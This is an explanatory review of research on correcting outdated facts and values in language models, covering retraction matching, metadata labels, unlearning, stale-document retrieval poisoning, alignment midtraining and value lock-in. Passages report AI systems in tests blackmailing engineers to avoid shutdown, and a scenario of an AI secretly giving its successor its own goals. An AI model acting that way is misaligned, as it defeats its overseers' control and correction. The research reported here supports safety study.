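Research papers are the easiest to match because most have a DOI, a permanent identifier. Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, distributes the Retraction Watch database. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page offers it as a single file and through an interface that programs can query. According to Crossref, the file is updated on working days, and each record gives the paper's DOI and shows whether the publisher or Retraction Watch reported it. A developer needs both sources because their coverage differs. In September 2023, publishers had registered just under 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while Retraction Watch listed 43,000.

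The developer then looks up the DOI of every paper in the corpus. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) shows that this works on a large scale. It began with 49,721 retraction records and had 39,449 left after cleaning them and matching them to a database of 137 million publications. If a corpus has no DOIs, the developer can match titles and years instead, as Gracia did in a search for retracted papers, though that search had to leave out short or non-unique titles.

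Developers can also use DOIs to find pages that repeat a retracted finding. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) used Crossref's records of links to find the Wikipedia pages that had cited retracted papers. A developer could search the links in other web pages the same way, but would miss any page that repeats a finding without linking to the paper.

Laws and technical standards are easier to correct because the publisher usually supplies the right wording. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* page states that published RFCs never change, so corrections go in a separate database, which programs can search by RFC number. Readers submit these corrections, so a developer should use only those marked as verified. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Handling Errata Reports* (2025) lists who verifies them, such as the Internet Engineering Steering Group for the task force's own standards.

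The official EU law website links each act to its corrigenda and its consolidated version. A developer could replace the whole act with the consolidated version, which also includes later amendments, or correct only the faulty passages. Of the 5,673 corrections that Gracia extracted, 5,445 gave both the old and the new wording, so a program could make most of the replacements.

### Removing the old text or replacing it

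Replacing a stale page with a current one shifts the balance between the two versions twice as much as removing the stale page. If there are *S* stale pages and a smaller number *C* of current ones, a developer must remove more than *S* − *C* stale pages, or replace more than (*S* − *C*)/2, to put the current version in the majority. With 600 stale pages and 400 current ones, that means removing 201 pages or replacing 101.

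A retracted paper usually has no corrected version to replace it, and removing it from the training data also removes whatever was sound in it. The Retraction Watch file gives the reasons for retractions, so a developer could keep papers retracted as duplicate publications but drop those with unreliable results. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, notices cited fake-paper businesses or manipulated peer review for 22%, duplicated or manipulated images for 17%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. A paper can be retracted for more than one reason.

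Research on dangerous capabilities suggests that removing text before training can be effective but imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as a "blunt instrument", because a classifier trained to find text about a dangerous subject also removes related knowledge. Filtering by a list of DOIs is more selective but misses more.

When a fact has changed, removing the old pages from the training data would leave a model with less information about history. A label showing when the old claim was true would be more useful.

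### Training with labels, then without them

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple way to label text by source, called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of pretraining, each document begins with the name of its website, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the name but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, which prepares the model for prompts that don't have them either.

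The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion weights and compared their average scores on ten tests, using prompts without labels.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No labels | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Website names for the first 90% | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Website names throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| A random string for each website, for the first 90% | 160 billion | 56.7 |

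MeCo matched ordinary training with a third less data. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but found gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion weights and with three datasets. The phase without labels was essential, because a model trained only with labels did much worse without them.

Random strings worked as well as real names, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may organise what it learns by source without ranking the sources. If the second explanation is right, correction labels could help a model keep two versions of a claim apart without making it more likely to repeat the corrected one.

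A label in the prompt might then lead the model to give the correct version. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer who had trained a model with a "current" label could add the same label to users' questions.

The phase without labels can undermine corrections, however, if it includes superseded pages, because the model then trains on old claims with no warning just before pretraining ends. A developer would therefore do better to label known superseded pages earlier in pretraining and leave them out of this phase.

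Labelling poor text may also work better than discarding it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compared training on documents of every quality level with training on only the better ones, using quality labels in both cases. Models trained only on the top level got worse once the good documents ran out and had to be repeated. On a fixed corpus, keeping all the documents gave better results. However, these tests measured general performance, and a well-written page can still be outdated.

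### Has anyone tested correction labels?

None of these pretraining experiments used labels for corrections or retractions, and apparently nobody has published one that did. Gracia recommends such labels for datasets but tested them only in prompts.

Results for other labels suggest that simply marking text "current" or "superseded" may not be very effective. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up pretraining, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from a quality score with three levels, but with scores at least ten times as fine, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. A correction label would have only a few possible values, like the score that didn't help. However, these experiments didn't measure whether labels affect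 which version of a claim a model prefers, and a label could do that without speeding up training.

Fan and colleagues also put labels after the text and trained the model to predict them. In that position, even the three-level quality score helped, and the model needed only 80 billion tokens to match the same baseline. A "retracted" label at the end of a paper could teach a model to recognise retracted papers, which the models in Thelwall's test rarely did. But the label would come too late to affect how the model learned the paper's claims.

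Two fine-tuning experiments test this more directly, and their results differ. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags to mark unreliable text, and the tags reduced what a model learned from it. This effect also appeared in models trained from scratch and grew with model size. The warnings in *Believe It or Not* barely weakened models' belief in plausible falsehoods. Only the tags came with earlier examples that showed what they meant, so correction labels might work better if a developer applied them consistently to thousands of documents whose corrected versions were also in the corpus.

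Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by training two models on the same corpus, one with labels on documents known to have been corrected and one without. They could then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the old and corrected wordings in unlabelled prompts.

### Making a trained model forget a claim

Journals often retract a paper after a model has learned from it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove such material from a finished model. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested unlearning on claims from 76 computer science papers, 78 medical papers and 91 papers retracted after 2024. All the papers were in Dolma, an open corpus used to train OLMo models.

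GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper and wrote eight questions about each, two in each of four formats, such as multiple choice and true or false. The researchers checked the questions with OLMo 3 and dropped claims with fewer than two usable question types. They split the remaining questions into two sets about the same claims. If unlearning with one set removed a claim, the model should also fail the other set's questions about it.

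One method, gradient difference, changes the model's weights θ to

θ′ = θ + η *w*_f ∇*L*_forget − η *w*_r ∇*L*_retain.

*L*_forget is the loss on the unwanted answers, and *L*_retain is the loss on the answers to keep. The update raises *L*_forget and lowers *L*_retain. The weights *w*_f and *w*_r set the balance between these two goals, and η is the learning rate. Another method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model, with a penalty that shrinks as their probability falls. The researchers also ran NPO with added training on the answers to keep, and the table includes that version.

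These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from cited papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
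| OLMo 3, NPO | 62.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions used in unlearning but lowered its score on the other questions by only six points, so the claims still appeared when the researchers asked about them differently. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular questions and answers instead of removing the claim.

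Their results for Llama with NPO don't fit that conclusion. Forgetting extended to the other questions, but the model also lost about 14 points on general knowledge and 17 on claims from papers that the retracted ones cited. On the medical papers, the same method reduced Llama's general knowledge score from 64.8% to 47.3%. In these experiments, unlearning was usually either too narrow to remove a claim or broad enough to damage other knowledge.

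A low score also doesn't always mean that a model has forgotten. When the researchers used the other question set for unlearning, Llama with NPO answered only 1.8% of those questions correctly, although guessing would get some of the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions right. The model may have learned to avoid the correct answers. In examples from the computer science papers, all the methods changed "true" to "false". That can be another mistake when a paper has been retracted, since a retraction for plagiarism doesn't make its finding false.

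Widely cited papers also seemed harder to unlearn. Forgetting was more likely to spread from one set of questions to the other when a paper had few citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that other articles had reinforced the claims of widely cited papers. If so, the best-known retracted findings would be among the hardest to remove.

The study tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they might have answered some questions by general reasoning, without having learned the claim from the paper. As a check, the researchers put the options in ten multiple-choice questions in every possible order. OLMo answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards, so it wasn't just choosing answers by their position, but it could still have reasoned its way to some of them.

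### Teaching a trained model the new version

Unlearning removes the old claim without supplying a correct one, so a developer may prefer to teach the model the correction. Tian and Rizoiu found that corrective training could restore a model's answers to direct questions about capitals, but the model still failed a game that used the same facts. Paul and colleagues didn't test methods that edit individual facts.

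Adding a new version of a fact without losing the old one is harder still. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) stored changing facts in adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model, and gave the adapters the current time. They then tested two versions of this system on 62 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair set before an update and the other after it. Neither version answered both questions in any pair correctly.

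The same model answered 59 of the 62 pairs correctly when its prompt contained the full dated history, and all 62 when the researchers retrieved four dated records for each question. In separate tests, the adapters stored facts and allowed individual facts to be deleted, so the difficulty was choosing the right version for the time. The model had only 3 billion weights, but the comparison supports looking facts up over storing every update in the weights.

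### Looking up current documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. The model can then give a current answer without any change to its weights. But the collection may contain old documents, and these can lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without them.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), using 317 changes to official guidance or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each change, they wrote a question and two short documents based on official sources, one current and one outdated. They asked each model the questions first without a document and then with the outdated one, and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong.

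This happened to 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's when the prompt had no instruction to trust the document. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table shows results with this instruction for all four subjects.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
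|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. These rates are high partly because the models were told to follow the outdated document. The prompts in the table also called that document "most current", but the label made no detectable difference once the models had that instruction. The rates of 30% and 37% are better evidence of how models behave without such pressure, though they rest on only about 50 questions per model.

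By contrast, models given current documents in the medical test corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own, and changed no correct answer to a wrong one. Retrieval therefore works well if the search finds the right document. Its main weakness is that models follow outdated documents too readily.

A publication date alone did little to prevent this. It shows when a document was written, but not whether anything has replaced it since. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues altered only the date of the question, so that the same old document was valid in one case and out of date in the other. Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer for 6 of the 50, and Llama 3.1 70B for 7. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched for all 50 and Llama for 47 to 50. Smaller models improved much less.

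Dated records may have worked so well for Siavoshian and colleagues because the full history included the update, so the model had evidence that a newer version existed. Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the old document. Supplying both versions doesn't always solve the problem, since Qwen2.5 failed more than half of the questions in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* even with the newer statement in the prompt. A search that returns several copies of an old claim may also hide the correction, given the effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found.

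Better ranking of the search results helped only slightly. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that combined relevance, date and signs that one document had replaced another, on sets with two outdated documents for every current one. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. The lists of retractions and corrigenda that identify old text in a training corpus could also identify it in search results, and would be a more reliable signal than age.

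### What carries over to the next model

When a developer trains the next model from scratch, a remedy carries over only if it changed something outside the old model's weights.

| Remedy | What a developer can reuse | What each new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removal or replacement | The cleaned text and the matching program | Matching again, with newer lists and newly crawled pages |
| Labels | The labelled text | Updated labels, and training with them from the start |
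| Unlearning or editing | The list of claims and the test questions | The whole procedure again |
| Looking up documents | The document collection and the search system | An up-to-date collection, and tests of how the new model uses it |

Developers have to keep removing old text from their training data because each crawl brings back copies of old pages, and journals keep retracting papers that are already in the corpus. But repeating the removal takes little extra work once a developer has a matching program, and anyone who trains on the cleaned dataset benefits.

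Labels also stay with the text, though a model has to be trained to use them. They can become outdated, since a paper labelled as sound this year may be retracted next year. It would be safer to store the DOI with the text and check the paper's status before each training run than to store a permanent label.

Unlearning is the least durable remedy. If the next model is trained on the same corpus, it will be exposed to the same claims, and the developer will have to repeat both the unlearning and the checks for damage. The developer could instead continue training the altered model, but replaying old text could bring the claim back. Paul and colleagues didn't test either case. Unlearning is therefore best suited to a model already in use, when a correction arrives too late to be included in its training.

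Successive models can search the same document collection, and an editor can correct it in minutes. However, these corrections do not remove the outdated associations a model learned in training, which can reappear whenever it answers without searching.

A maintained list of corrections would support all four remedies, but no such list exists for attitudes that people have abandoned. To counter these attitudes, developers may have to add text that shows the values they want, such as examples of good AI behaviour.

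## Can values learned from old text be corrected in the same way?

A model can learn values as well as facts from old text. A value here means a tendency to judge or choose in a certain way, such as assuming that an engineer is a man. Values are harder to correct than facts because a text can convey a value without containing any error. A management guide from 2015, for example, might be written as if everyone works in the office.

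*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, by Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), uses remote work as an example of a changing norm. People used to see remote work as unprofessional or less productive, but many industries now accept it, so a model trained mainly on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic could reinforce the old view. Researchers have studied extensively how to update a model's facts, but Stanczak and colleagues say that using the same methods to change norms is underexplored.

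People may also disagree about whether the newer attitude is better, so a developer who updates a value has to take a side. Plenty of managers still prefer to have their staff in the office, for example, whereas nobody seriously disputes who the British prime minister is. Norms also differ from place to place, so a suggestion to spend the evening in a bar may be welcome in one country and offensive in another.

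### What models learn from stories about AI

Experiments on correcting values have mostly concerned how an AI system should behave. Much of the writing on this subject is older than today's assistants, and some of the best-known examples are about machines that turn on people, such as HAL 9000 in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When a base model is prompted to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on such stories to predict what the assistant does next. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this expectation the alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular character.

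To test whether text about AI affects this mix, they trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

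The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two answers each, one aligned with human intentions and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article and podcast questions, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each of these questions. None were based on the textbook questions.

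The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
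| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Bad examples added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples to the base model's training reduced misaligned choices far more than removing text about AI did. This matters for old text in general because a developer can add examples of a newer attitude without finding every page that expresses the old one.

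Post-training used 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. It narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. When the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples throughout.

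The lower rows of the table show that a developer doesn't have to start from scratch. Adding good examples only in midtraining took about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth of the amount used when they were added throughout training, and had a larger effect on the base model. This fits the earlier finding that text near the end of training has more influence. But the effect was less durable. After post-training, misaligned choices rose from 6% to 24% when the good examples had appeared only in midtraining, and from 9% to 13% when they had appeared throughout.

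The added text modestly reduced general ability. Across seven tests, the models with good examples scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model.

### Did the models' values change?

Random guessing would give the misaligned answer half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% isn't strong evidence that it had learned to predict bad behavior from AI. Its answers also depended more on the order of the options than any other model's in the study. The model given bad examples throughout training chose the misaligned answer 51% of the time, which is no different from guessing. The 67% and 74% for models given bad examples late in training are better evidence that such text can teach a model to make bad choices.

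The result for the model with text removed is also hard to interpret. The list of terms included "OpenAI" and "large language models" as well as "Skynet", so the researchers removed neutral text about AI along with the frightening stories. The improvement from 45% to 31% could come from removing either kind of text.

The main objection to the good examples is that the synthetic documents closely resembled the article questions. Tice and colleagues also tried stories in which AI characters behave well, including public-domain novels rewritten with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well. They acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. They also suggest that fiction spends most of its words on plot and scenery, so a model learns less about AI from each page.

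Misaligned choices on the textbook questions fell from 40% to 6%, although no documents had been written for those questions. This is the best evidence that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, so the textbook questions are close to the training documents. On a general personality test, the good examples lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed other traits.

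Tice and colleagues also checked that their questions detect real misalignment. They fine-tuned their models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to cause broader misbehaviour, and the models then chose the misaligned answer much more often. But all four main models became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on good examples, so its pretraining gave it no consistent protection.

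Another puzzling result is that the model with bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary model after post-training, at 27% against 35%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But bad examples added late had the opposite effect, which the researchers cannot clearly explain. They trained only one model for each condition because of the cost, so chance may also have played a part.

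It is also unclear how much good examples would add to stronger post-training. The researchers gave the same questions to OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two ordinary open models of about the same size. After their own post-training, these models chose the misaligned answer 17% and 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model trained with good examples throughout. The models differed in many other ways, such as their pretraining data, but a developer can reach a similar score without this method.

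### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, without any safety training.

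On the original multiple-choice questions, the model with good documents did best and the one with bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher.

The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the models with good and bad documents scored about the same. The model with good documents did better on a test of blackmail, but the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model without extra documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by writing code, all three models had similar average scores.

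This isn't an exact replication, since OpenAI used a different kind of post-training and added documents only in midtraining. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. But a developer who wants to correct a model's values needs the change to carry over to realistic situations, and in this experiment it did not.

Anthropic has been more optimistic. In tests published in 2025, its models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The company now believes the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this behaviour, which included training on synthetic documents about Claude's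 constitution, the written principles Anthropic wants it to follow. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report that this method improved Claude's behaviour in agent tests that its training had not covered, and that the effect could persist through later reinforcement learning.

These results may differ from OpenAI's because the documents had different content. OpenAI's documents described AI systems in particular situations, while Anthropic's discussed general principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also used documents about principles, and found that two models could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on documents about different principles. Nobody has compared the two kinds of document in the same model with the same tests, so this explanation remains a guess.

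### Stating a value and acting on it

Baines and colleagues tested how well values learned from documents withstand contrary examples. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow a charter that shares the work fairly, and in another they hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments that fit both principles.

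They then tested the models on cases where the principles gave different answers. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of cases when trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% when trained on documents about profit. The fine-tuning examples fitted both principles equally well, so the difference came from the documents.

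But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with assignments that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. When they made the opposite change for the second model, it chose the cheapest crew in only 46%.

The first model could still explain the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who tested it with questions would have missed the change. This problem is smaller for facts. A model that gives the new prime minister's name whenever someone asks has largely been corrected, but a model can answer that men and women are equally suited to a job and still rank the men's applications higher.

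The charter experiment suggests that a few clear examples of a newer attitude might override what a model has learned from a large amount of old text, at least in similar situations. But a few examples of the old attitude in the post-training data could undo the correction just as easily. The charter was also invented, so the models had no earlier text to support it. A real social attitude has support throughout the corpus, which could make it harder to override.

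Fine-tuning can't cover every situation in which an attitude matters, so the researchers also tested two clauses of the charter that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised GLM's compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. To change a model's attitude, developers may therefore need text that shows people acting on the new attitude in many settings, not just a general statement of principle.

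Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, midtraining on the charter made a difference of 34% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 8% with reinforcement learning when the model did not reason before answering. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than those in public use.

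### Do models return to what they learned first?

If post-training changes values only superficially, an old attitude could reappear when a developer trains the model further. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to instil beliefs about values, gives this concern as a reason not to rely on post-training alone. It cites *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which calls the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

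Their theory starts from the link between prediction and compression. A computer can store a text in fewer bits if a model predicts it well, so a model's loss on a dataset also measures how well it compresses that dataset. Ji and colleagues ask what happens to a model trained on a large dataset (the pretraining text) and a small one (the post-training text) when a developer adds a little new text. They derive an approximate rule,

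|*D*ᵢ| × Δᵢ ≈ constant,

where |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i* and Δᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

For example, Tice and colleagues trained their model on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in the first stage of post-training. The rule implies that a small amount of new text would change the model's fit to the post-training data about 140 times as much as its fit to the earlier text.

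Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that undoing alignment is easier than adding to it. They saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and recorded each copy's answers. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one, though the difference was sometimes tiny.

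The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more desirable text did better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse than that of models that had seen less. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, and in versions of one model with more pretraining.

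These results are weaker evidence for a return to pretraining than they first appear. In the first test, every copy had already received some fine-tuning, so the later copies were going back to a recent state, not to the pretrained model. In the second, the new examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the models could have been learning something new instead of reverting. A model that starts higher would also fall faster, because the new examples contradict more of what it predicts. But that wouldn't explain why it ended up lower, and the lower endpoint is the strongest evidence for rebound.

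The theory also assumes the model learned all the text together, so it ignores the order of training. The experiments on date order showed that recent text can have far more influence than its share would suggest. Ji and colleagues name another limitation, an assumption about how the probabilities of different texts are distributed, which they haven't checked against real data.

Tice and colleagues ran a fairer test of reversion, using later text unrelated to the value. After post-training, they fine-tuned their models on another 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code. The models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rate as before this fine-tuning, and did not drift back towards the rates of the base models. A different mix of text might still have caused a reversal.

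*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the idea of elasticity but finds that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, with the most coming from those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. If so, a developer could protect a corrected value by checking for such examples before further training. Overall, training on harmful or contradictory text can quickly undo post-training, but there is only weak evidence that models drift back to old values by themselves.

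### Nine centuries of attitudes

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built separate language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st to study how moral attitudes change over centuries. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and other texts dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century, they continued the pretraining of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on that century's texts. They then fine-tuned all 18 models to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to contain no moral views or references to any period.

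To compare the models' values, the researchers asked the models 5,104 questions drawn from moral dilemmas and established questionnaires. They summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions, such as how likely a model is to follow one moral rule when it conflicts with another. They also measured trends in the texts and found, for instance, that religious content peaked in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and fell sharply after the 17th.

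These models are only rough stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 was first trained on a huge amount of modern text, and further training on old books would not have erased everything it learned. The surviving texts are also almost all in English and come mostly from people who could write and publish. A difference between two centuries may partly reflect a change in the texts from sermons to court records.

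The researchers use the models to set three tasks for alignment methods. The first is to track values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict how they will change next. The third tests whether moral change speeds up or slows down when an AI model and a model representing people influence each other.

For the last two tasks, the score rewards resemblance to later centuries. If *s*(*k*) is the similarity between a model's values and those of century *k*, with the centuries numbered from 1 to 9, the score for that model is

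Σₘ max *s*(*k*) for *k* ≥ *m*.

The sum has one term for each of the nine centuries. A close match with the 21st century counts in every term, while a match with the 13th counts only in the first.

This assumes that later values are better. The assumption holds for the researchers' example, the abolition of slavery, but societies have also become less tolerant at times. The score also can't identify a mistake that people are still making in the 21st century. Recency weighting has the same weakness when a developer applies it to values, because it makes a model follow the latest attitudes. The researchers warn that following them exactly would reinforce the status quo. Predicting the next change could avoid this, but only if past trends are a reliable guide to what people should value.

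It's also unclear whether ordinary models have become less stereotyped as their training data has grown. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask successive models the same questions before and after post-training, because an assistant may have learned to avoid a stereotype that its base model still favours. They would also need access to the training data to separate the effect of newer text from that of better filtering. Given how models in the charter experiment behaved, the tests should include decisions, such as ranking job applications, as well as direct questions about attitudes.

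### When people also learn from the models

People can also learn values from models. If they adopt a model's views and repeat them online, the next model learns those views from what looks like new human text. *ProgressGym* warns that this could lead to value lock-in, in which today's moral mistakes become permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could happen and defines lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or disappear.

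Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user gathers evidence and also takes account of the AI's estimate, giving it a weight λ₂. The AI learns from every user's estimate with a weight λ₁. The problem is that users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. Every time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

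(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new evidence adds only a fixed amount at each step. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1.

That condition seems easy to meet because it assumes the AI adds up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged their opinions instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The researchers also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition.

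They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people. Each held an opinion on a disputed question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the agents consulted an authority that had read all their opinions, and then updated their own. On all four questions, divided opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the instructions told the agents how far to trust the authority, and no new events in the simulation could change their minds. Real people have other sources and may be harder to persuade.

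For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, variety also fell after updates on all six measures, though only two of the declines were statistically significant.

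The researchers describe this as early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure covers only what people wrote about, so a user who asks a new version for help with fewer subjects may not have changed any opinions. Research on social media also suggests caution, because studies disagree about whether recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers, and reviews have not reached a clear conclusion.

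Opinion can become less varied without harm. In a society where almost everyone rejects slavery, few people would want more variety of opinion on the subject. Lock-in on a factual question is bad when the group settles on a false answer, but to tell whether lock-in on a value is bad, someone first has to judge whether the attitude that won was the right one.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also describes forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without copying people. In some of the WildChat data, variety may have grown because users discovered new things to do with the models. Fact-checking can correct an outdated name or number, but it helps less with an attitude that involves no factual error. Changing such attitudes depends more on people who disagree with the prevailing view. Stanczak and colleagues regard this disagreement as healthy and argue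 that the communities a model affects should help decide which values it learns and be able to revise those values as their own views change.
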